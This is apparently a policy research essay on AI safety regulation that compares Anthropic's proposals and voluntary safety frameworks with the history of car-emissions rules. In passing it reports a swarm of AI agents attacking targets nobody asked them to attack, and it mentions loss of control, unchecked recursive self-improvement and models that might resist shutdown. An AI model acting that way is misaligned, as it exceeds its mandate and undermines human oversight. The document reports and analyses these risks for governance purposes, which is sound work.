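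By June he thought the evidence had arrived, most clearly in the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model. He asked for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block models that failed, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

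Amodei stopped arguing that the science was immature, at least in public, once he thought the risks were clearer. This bears on the suspicion that companies make that argument to postpone binding law.

Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the call for a slowdown that Karpf criticised. Amodei was alarmed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Besides the outside evaluators, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He argued that current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot from them, so an extra year or two would be more useful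 now than in 2023.

Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

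The outside evaluators may be an example of a race to the top. After Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman may have had other reasons, since the incident that alarmed Amodei involved OpenAI's agents. A race to the top can spread practices that help a company hire people or win customers, but it's less clear how it would spread a practice that makes a company fall behind.

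Amodei doesn't rely on it alone. His November essay warns that a single company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public, and it therefore proposes a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five elements:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
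2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a developer may use a much more capable model to build the next one.
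5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this voluntarily. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. Both steps delay the company's work only briefly, and Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes.

### A floor for the states

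A federal AI law could set a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which overrides them. This choice may affect whether stronger measures can follow interim ones as much as anything else in the law. A weak ceiling would stop states from tightening their rules after Congress has acted.

In his November essay, Amodei says a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard, and that companies that comply should still be open to lawsuits over harm they cause. Anthropic's position had been looser. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported in June that the company wanted Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Then someone leaked a federal draft Anthropic had written. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, translates a December post in which Amodei admits the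 draft overrode state law too broadly. He says he hadn't read the draft and that Anthropic never meant it as a complete bill.

That may well be true, but legislators work with drafts, and this one would have weakened the floor he now defends. That partly supports Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals are open to revision when they get in Anthropic's way. But the revisions published since June have made the proposals stricter.

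In the same post, Amodei defends starting small. He argues that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, had no chance in its original form because every large AI company detested it, and that the campaign for it helped unite the opponents of regulation. Levin and colleagues say something similar about sweeping laws. But California's legislature passed an amended version before the governor vetoed it, so a fairly strong first law was possible. Amodei also says that the weaker law California passed in 2025 let Anthropic push for stronger ones in other states. The order of events is consistent with this, but he doesn't show that the first law made the others easier to pass.

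### Mowshowitz's objection and the employees' statement

A leading company can do more to move its competitors towards safer practices, but Amodei concedes that his strategy of staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the harm from Anthropic's race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, outweighs the benefit. Competitors may copy Anthropic's safety practices, but they also race to match its models. This could still be worthwhile if the practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can lead a race to the top from second place, so Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

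Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's evidence comes mostly from his own experience of hiring, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. Mowshowitz objects to the race, but he strongly agrees with Amodei that the law should leave states free to go further and keep companies liable for harm.

Many people inside the companies also doubt that a good example is enough. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says that AI research may soon be automated, that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools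 for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories don't ask the government to slow anything down yet. In Pahle and colleagues' terms, they want to remove the barrier of weak institutions before anyone has to overcome the political barrier. The statement names no regulator, speed limit or date, which probably made it easier for employees of competing companies to sign.

It leaves open who would control the tools. One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing them before the government gets involved. Gomez would presumably see that as another step towards a cartel. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies could also preserve their current ranking, even if every signatory was worried only about safety.

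### Capital and regulatory debt

Karpf writes that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money". If so, both the critics and the supporters of interim measures may overestimate their effect. A small developer that doesn't have to publish a safety framework still can't afford a data centre. Vipra and Korinek's account of natural monopoly implies that the companies with the most capital and chips would probably lead whether safety rules were strict, weak or absent.

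*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) extends the argument to the markets around AI. The term "regulatory debt" is adapted from "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that make later work harder. A government builds up regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

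AI developers use cloud computing to train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, and they reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Large technology companies run these markets, and Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never dealt with the problems in them. A new developer with an excellent safety record might still have to rent computing power from Google and sell its app through Google's store while competing with Google's models.

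One of their examples of a shortcut is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, but it set no general rule for when it would impose one again.

They are also sceptical of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. FINRA enforces federal law under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version without a similar law and agency behind it would be weaker. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also thinks self-regulation isn't enough, and wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest.

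Ramzanali and Lenhart say that laws covering only a few frontier companies may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete", and they want a new agency that would also promote competition and protect data. Their argument doesn't support the stronger claim that safety measures matter little.

Companies fight some of these rules hard, which suggests that the rules make a difference. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention reports that Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Companies might resist a harmless rule because they fear what comes after it, but that would mean they think interim measures can lead to further change.

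Capital also explains who builds AI better than it explains who decides the rules. Large brokers can dominate Wall Street while a public agency decides what they may sell. A rule about pace would also limit what a company can do with its capital. A 14-day wait hardly matters to an investor, but a six-month wait might. So the measures now in force may change little, and some proposed ones may change a lot.

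### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four points on which evidence could change people's minds.

One disagreement is whether provisional rules lead to binding ones or take their place. Supporters of introducing rules in stages expect disclosure to lead to testing, and testing to lead to a power to block dangerous models. Critics expect each voluntary promise to become a reason to postpone legislation. People who think capital decides which developers lead would add that even a binding rule leaves the cloud and data markets as they were.

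They also disagree about who should control approval. Critics fear a system in which developers choose and pay the people who judge them. Amodei wants the government to have the final say, but to have to justify its decisions, for instance in court. He thinks agencies with arbitrary power are often more lenient than agencies that have to give reasons. But Dickinson's warning about ossification suggests that requiring such justification can also make an agency slow to revise its rules.

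For new companies, the most important question is whom the rules exempt or support. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and also meet another size threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Exempting smaller developers answers the complaint that safety rules burden them. But if their main obstacle is capital, an exemption won't help them much, and cheaper computing power would help more.

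Finally, the rules may lock in one technical approach. A compute threshold is based on the assumption that more training computation makes a model more dangerous, and current tests are designed for current kinds of model. Sequencing works well if these remain the right things to measure, but if they don't, the auditors and officials who were supposed to push for stricter rules may defend outdated ones. Those who think capital decides the outcome would reply that investors have already chosen the approach by paying for the data centres.

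## Car emissions: when provisional targets tightened and when they delayed

Car pollution is a good test of whether provisional measures lead to stricter ones or replace them, because governments have tried both voluntary promises and binding rules on the same industry since the 1950s. In two of the episodes below, carmakers made an agreement as a group, while in the other two, governments used technology-forcing regulation, which sets a standard that no existing technology can meet so that companies have to develop new technology. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example.

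### The smog agreement

By the early 1950s, researchers had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars, but nobody had a proven way to clean up the exhaust. The American carmakers agreed to work on the problem together. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, describes their 1955 contract, under which the companies shared patents and technical data on pollution controls. None of them could publish its research or offer a device to the public unless all the others consented.

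Sharing research made sense while people knew so little. The consent rule was harder to justify, because it let the slowest company hold back the fastest. It could also keep officials from learning that one company was able to do what the others called impossible.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. Time magazine reported that the suit focused on a "blow-by" device, which fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. The companies put it on all their cars starting with the 1963 models. The department said they could have done so a year earlier but agreed to wait. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint research that the government said it wanted.

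California had already found a way to require exhaust controls without the carmakers' consent. Under a 1960 state law, new cars had to have them once the state had certified two workable devices, and in 1964 it certified four, all from companies outside the car industry. The carmakers had said that they couldn't control exhaust on their 1966 models, but they then did so with their own systems, rejecting devices from two outside companies, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry. So the outside companies helped bring the deadline forward but got little business from it.

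No court ever decided whether the companies had conspired. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the same California court, reports that a grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. A Justice Department memo had recommended criminal prosecution, according to a list of documents published by Care for Crash Victims. In October 1969 the court approved a settlement, called a consent decree, in which the companies admitted nothing.

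States and cities then asked the court to make the companies install pollution controls on cars they had already sold. The court dismissed the claims in 1973, even while assuming for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay. The judge reasoned that antitrust law protects competition and offers no remedy for dirty air. The decree could therefore stop the companies from agreeing to delay again, but it couldn't make up for the earlier delay.

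Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the decree also stopped carmakers from sharing their emissions research, so that by the early 1970s nobody knew what the best available technology could do. In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies tried to let the decree lapse. The court blocked them in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) because they had skipped legal steps, including asking for public comment. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then replaced the decree. It allowed joint research but still banned agreements to delay installing pollution controls, and it expired after five years.

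That distinction is relevant to AI companies' request for antitrust relief, although they propose to delay a dangerous product, whereas the carmakers were accused of delaying a safeguard.

The agreement did not change which companies built cars or what they built, and it left them in control of the timing until California and then the federal government took over.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

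The 1970 Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount by 1976. Congress set these targets over the industry's objections. The law professor Ann Carlson writes in Resilience's *How California's war on smog ... made everyone's air cleaner* (2026) that Congress knew the technology wasn't ready. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, had warned that the company might have to stop producing cars after January 1, 1975.

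The deadline was the provisional part, because the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend it for one year if the companies couldn't comply.

The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals that turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Eugene Houdry, an engineer known for his work in oil refining, invented an early version in the 1950s, but leaded gasoline ruined it. Facing a deadline, carmakers worked with Corning Glass and the metals company Engelhard on converters for cars that ran on unleaded gasoline, which the EPA ordered gas stations to sell.

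The carmakers also asked for more time. When William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, refused to suspend the deadline, they took him to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back for Ruckelshaus to reconsider. Leventhal saw that a deadline the government might relax could hurt the company best prepared to meet it. Ford seemed to be ahead of its rivals, but if GM or Chrysler missed the deadline, the government would probably loosen the limits for everyone, and Ford would have paid for equipment it no longer needed.

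Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year but set interim limits for it. He also let California set stricter limits that would require catalytic converters. He hoped for what he called "continued momentum" while limiting the risks of introducing a new technology nationwide all at once. California was the largest car market in the United States, so carmakers had good reason to design for it. GM put converters on nearly all its American cars for 1975.

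Congress later postponed the full limits as well. *Auto Emissions* (Duval, 1975), a set of White House papers, includes a report of a House subcommittee bill that would have delayed them to 1980, with further leeway on nitrogen oxides. Congress eventually moved the deadline to 1981 and weakened the nitrogen oxide limit. *Multi-dimensional struggles in the greening of industry* (Penna and Geels, 2012) attributes the loss of momentum to fading public concern, competing issues, customers' limited interest in clean exhaust, and strong industry resistance.

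But postponement worked differently here than under the smog agreement. Interim limits stayed in force, and companies had to argue in public that they couldn't do better. According to Vinsel, the EPA's hearings and technical assessments established what the industry could achieve, which filled the gap the consent decree had left. Competitors could also contradict each other. Honda, for example, told the agency that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter.

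New cars emit over 99% less smog-forming pollution than cars from the 1970s, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver*. The same companies built both, mostly using the same kind of engine with a catalytic converter added. The larger change was that public agencies now set the limits and dates that carmakers once settled among themselves.

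### Europe's promise of 140 grams

In the mid-1990s, the European Union wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. It relied on promises from carmakers instead of making this a law. In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009.

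The association said it assumed the promise would replace any new regulation of carbon dioxide from cars. The European Commission accepted the promise but kept the option of proposing a law if the industry fell short. In 2000 the EU began requiring national governments to report the emissions of new cars every year.

The average was about 154 grams in 2008, according to the European Environment Agency, and reached 140 two years late. Much of the improvement came from diesel engines, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than gasoline engines but more nitrogen oxides. Diesel's share of new cars in western Europe rose from less than a quarter in 1995 to more than half in 2008.

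The promise failed partly because it was collective. No company had its own target, so a company that made heavy cars could leave the cuts to companies that made small ones. The companies paid no penalty when the group missed its target.

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted one in April 2009. The regulation gave each manufacturer a target, in grams per kilometre, that depended on the average mass *M* of its new cars in kilograms:

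target = 130 + 0.0457 × (*M* − 1372)

A manufacturer whose cars averaged 1,572 kilograms was allowed average emissions of about 139 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The requirement covered 65% of each manufacturer's cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. The fine eventually rose to €95 per car for every gram over the target, so a company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 grams would owe €475 million.

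Incumbents influenced this law too. The mass formula suited German companies that made heavy cars, and lobbying helped push the deadline for full compliance from 2012 to 2015. Yet the industry met the 130-gram target two years early. According to official figures, average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by nearly 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015.

Those figures make the regulation look more effective than it was, because they come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared test results with drivers' actual fuel use. It found that real emissions were about 9% higher than official ones for cars sold in 2001, and 42% higher for cars sold in 2015. Applying these gaps to the official averages suggests that real emissions from new cars fell by only about 8% over that period, compared with the official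 30%. A binding target strengthened companies' incentive to do well on the test as well as their incentive to cut emissions.

The voluntary promise seems to have delayed the law, probably by several years, but also helped prepare it. The EU had wanted 120 grams by 2005 and ended up requiring 130 by 2015. However, a strict law in 1998 would have needed support from governments that wanted to protect their carmakers, and nobody can show that enough of them would have given it. Because the promise included a number and a date, the annual reports left no doubt that the industry had missed its target. They also provided data for the law that followed.

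The same companies kept making mostly the same kinds of car, while control over the target moved from the industry association to the EU.

### California's zero-emission mandate

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required large carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant electric cars. These had to make up 2% of each company's sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reports that the requirement didn't seem especially dramatic at the time, because it was a small part of a large programme for cleaner cars and fuels.

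The board expected to revise the rule and planned to review it every two years. A company that sold more electric cars than required could save the extra credits or sell them to a competitor. A company that sold too few could buy credits or pay a fine of $5,000 for each car it fell short. Small manufacturers had no quota but could still earn and sell credits, which became important when Tesla began selling electric cars.

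Collantes and Sperling attribute much of the board's power to its independence. The board can make decisions without approval from the governor or the legislature. Members vote in public and must disclose their contacts with interested parties. But the board's independence is limited, because the governor can replace members at any time and the legislature controls the budget. Sperling joined the board in 2007, so he isn't an entirely detached observer.

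The first reviews made the rule much weaker. In 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 and 2001, and in return the large carmakers agreed to put 3,750 electric cars on the road as a demonstration. In 1998 it let very clean gasoline cars count towards part of the 2003 requirement.

*Strategies of Incumbent Car Manufacturers in Sustainability Transitions* (Wesseling, 2015) describes how carmakers argued that nobody wanted electric cars while making demand look smaller than it was. GM reportedly hid its waiting lists. GM and Toyota funded a study that concluded the average consumer wouldn't take an electric Toyota RAV4 even for free.

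Some companies complied as cheaply as possible by selling "neighbourhood electric vehicles", which were little more than golf carts. GM planned to give away 5,000 of them to earn credits, while sponsoring a state bill to keep them off streets with speed limits above 25 miles per hour. DaimlerChrysler, which sold the vehicles, complained that the bill would make them useless.

### From opposition towards support

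Wesseling's dissertation contains two studies of how carmakers responded to the mandate. In the first, published as an article in 2014 with Sperling as a co-author, the team collected 1,140 comments on the mandate by carmakers and their associations from public hearings, letters and the regulator's documents between 2000 and 2013. The team also interviewed 16 people, including regulators, company representatives and supporters of the mandate.

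The researchers classified each comment as opposing the mandate, trying to shape its details, or supporting it. A second person checked the coding and agreed closely. The table gives the results for individual companies but not their associations.

| Review | Main change to the mandate | Comments opposing it | Comments supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hybrids could meet part of the requirement | About 75% | 0% |
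| 2003 | Two-year delay; a small number of hydrogen cars could replace many electric ones | 52% | 4% |
| 2008 | Plug-in hybrids could meet part of the requirement | 21% | 32% |
| 2012 | Much higher sales requirements for 2018 to 2025 | 5% | 42% |

The remaining comments tried to shape the rule, often to help one company at another's expense. Toyota, which led in hybrids, wanted credits for them, and GM opposed this. In 2012 BMW persuaded the board to create a category with generous credits for electric cars with a small backup engine, like the one it was about to sell. Ford called the credits excessive. Wesseling argues that as companies invested in different technologies, these disputes broke up their united opposition.

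In the second study, *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015) compared the companies' comments with their patents and sales. Companies that developed cleaner cars generally became friendlier to the mandate. GM opposed the mandate outright in 84% of its comments between 2000 and 2006, but in 18% between 2007 and 2013, when it was selling the Volt, a plug-in hybrid. Nissan, which launched the electric Leaf in 2010, supported the mandate in 97% of its comments in the later period. Chrysler also softened its opposition but developed very little, perhaps because it depended on a government bailout.

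This looks like incumbent reorientation, but the rule got weaker at each review until 2012, so companies had less to oppose, and the record leaves out private lobbying. The companies' associations also never supported the mandate. In 2012 they made 53 opposing comments, while individual companies made only 7. With companies and associations combined, opposition made up about a quarter of all comments in both 2008 and 2012. So the large fall in opposition after 2001 is real, but some of the later improvement came from companies leaving the opposition to their associations.

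### Credits and Tesla

The mandate also created a company that wanted it to be stricter. Tesla sold only electric cars, so it had spare credits, which it sold to competitors including GM and Chrysler. A stricter rule would increase its competitors' need for credits. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, in the first quarter of 2013. It earned $68 million that quarter from selling California-type zero-emission credits and would have lost money without those sales.

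Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* puts Tesla's income from regulatory credits at more than $10 billion since 2017. That total includes credits from other emissions programmes, so not all of it came from California's rule.

Of the four measures, this one most plausibly changed both who builds cars and what they build. Electric cars made up about a quarter of new car sales in California in 2024, and Tesla, founded in 2003, sold more of them than any established carmaker. But the mandate was only one cause. The Davis Vanguard article cites a US Department of Energy estimate that battery costs fell by about 90% between 2008 and 2023. It also quotes Sperling, who says the future of electric cars became obvious only once batteries were cheap. In his view, the mandate helped early on by making carmakers build prototypes and by encouraging governments to fund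 battery research.

### How Congress overturned California's waiver

California can set its own car standards only if the EPA grants it a waiver from federal law. The California Air Resources Board counts more than 100 waivers over 50 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)* says that the rules approved in 2013 required electric cars to reach about 8% of sales by 2025, and that the industry complied.

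In 2022 the board adopted a much stricter rule that required zero-emission cars and some plug-in hybrids to make up 35% of sales for model year 2026 and 100% by 2035. The EPA granted the waiver in December 2024. In May 2025 Congress voted to overturn it, along with two waivers for trucks, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. California and ten other states sued, arguing that Congress had used a procedure that doesn't apply to waivers.

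The first Trump administration also withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, but the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Restoring a waiver would be harder this time because the procedure Congress used prevents the EPA from approving a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law.

Carlson wrote in Resilience in April 2026 that the three waivers were still overturned and that the Trump administration had also sued California to invalidate its sales mandates. The state had set aside money to replace federal tax incentives for electric cars and was looking for other ways to reduce pollution, though Carlson considers these less powerful than setting its own standards. Electric-car technology has kept spreading, especially in China, but control of the rules has shifted back towards the federal government.

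### What separated tightening from delay

The two measures that caused the most delay were collective promises by carmakers. The smog agreement stopped companies from moving ahead without their competitors' consent, and the European promise let each company rely on the others. The Clean Air Act, California's mandate and the 2009 European law gave every large company its own obligation. Companies still lobbied against these rules, but a company that was ahead could now gain when its competitors struggled.

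Collantes reached a similar conclusion with a game-theory model in his dissertation, *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*. In the model, a regulator sets standards and each carmaker decides how far to comply, knowing that a competitor is making the same choice. Competition tends to prevent the companies from colluding, and the regulator can use this to get better results for the public. Leventhal's worry about Ford suggests that a regulator can lose this advantage if it loosens a standard whenever the slowest company fails, because the fastest company then has less reason to invest next time.

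Deadlines helped mostly by making failure visible. Carmakers missed the original deadlines in all three cases that had them. The smog agreement had no deadline, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a year without progress reflected the normal pace of research or deliberate delay.

Regular reviews also do not reliably tighten targets. California weakened its mandate five times between 1996 and 2008 before tightening it in 2012. Some of those changes were reasonable, since batteries were too expensive and a rule that nobody could meet might not have survived. In *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, Carlson and Burtraw argue that climate policies must be able to adapt to new information while lasting longer than the political coalition that created them. Reviews let policies adapt, but they also give companies a regular opportunity to ask for relief.

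Wesseling's interviewees said that carmakers didn't try to influence the mandate through payments or political connections between 2000 and 2013, partly because the regulator's independent structure made those tactics ineffective. The companies used studies, public arguments and lawsuits instead. However, the regulator's independence from California's politicians did not protect it from Congress.

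A competitor that profits from strict rules may be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI. Tesla made money when other carmakers missed their emissions targets, and it sold cars that could replace theirs. An AI developer with better safeguards may win some customers, but no rule yet requires competitors with worse safeguards to pay it.

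## Voluntary AI safety frameworks and their passage into law

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework. No law required it, and Anthropic could change it at any time. By the end of 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all written safety frameworks into their rules for the most capable models. This resembles the better episodes in the history of car emissions, when a weak measure helped prepare a stronger one. But developers still write most of what these laws enforce, and they dropped some of their firmest promises while lawmakers were making frameworks compulsory.

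### From threshold to safeguard

To write a safety framework, a developer picks a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and promises specific extra safeguards for models that reach that threshold. It then tests new models to see whether they do.

Anthropic went through these steps when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model crossed one of its thresholds if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The tests didn't prove that Opus 4 could, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it applied its next level of safeguards. These included filters that block answers useful for making such weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

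Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. This may have been reasonable, because such employees are very hard to stop. Still, Anthropic was able to change the requirement just before it had to meet it, without anyone else's permission.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works similarly, with two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These people know the models better than outsiders do, but they all work for OpenAI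 or sit on its board.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that companies' frameworks share many elements, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and a procedure for updating the policy. A provisional rule needs an update procedure because the first version will contain mistakes, but a company can also use the procedure to remove a promise that has become expensive to keep.

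### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 the UK government published a paper on emerging safety practices. It described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause development or release if the safeguards weren't in place. OpenAI published its first framework that December. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the framework limits both release and further development according to a model's risk.

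At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

The first promise could be checked because it had a date. By the end of 2025, about a dozen of the twenty companies had published a framework. The second promise was much harder to check, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models. The companies also reported on their own progress. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) called itself "a leader in AI security", which may be true but is not an independent assessment.

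### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act gives few details on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission published the code in July 2025.

The code follows the structure of the companies' frameworks. A developer that signs it must write a framework, define risk levels, explain which safeguards apply at each level, and report to the Commission's AI Office. It must also report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

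Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

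Developers still propose their own thresholds, but they no longer decide the rules alone, because a public authority can now find those thresholds inadequate.

### Three state laws

California first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Amodei considers a mistake. The 2024 bill would have required annual outside audits and let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), became the basis for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In its legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on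 transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies most of its duties only to the largest developers. They have to do the following:

- Publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
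- Publish any major change to the framework within 30 days, with the reasons for it.
- Before releasing a new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

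The developer still chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. If it sets a very high threshold for danger, the state can require it to disclose that publicly but can't order it to lower the threshold.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing the bill in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them from January 2027.

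Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $300 million. A state lawsuit could still hurt a developer's reputation, but the penalty alone wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain a lot from breaking its framework.

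The history of these laws supports both sides. Voluntary frameworks became partly binding, but in California and New York, disclosure laws replaced bills that would have held companies accountable for what they release. Without the frameworks, lawmakers might have insisted on the stronger bills or passed nothing.

### What developers added and withdrew

Meanwhile, the developers were revising the frameworks themselves. The table lists the main changes in 2025 and 2026.

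| Developer | Added or strengthened | Weakened or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review of some reports (2026) | Protection against theft by some insiders (May 2025); the promise to pause (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Guidelines for safety documentation before training continues (September 2026) | Persuasion as a tracked risk; the promise to keep its safeguards whatever competitors do (April 2025) |
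| Google DeepMind | Thresholds for harmful manipulation; attention to models that might resist shutdown; safety reviews for some internal uses (September 2025) | A warning that its own adoption of the measures may depend on other developers (February 2025) |

Anthropic made the most important withdrawal. Its earlier policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes its commitment to pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an attempt to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

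The staff member who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But he admits that it was easy to get the impression Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its word.

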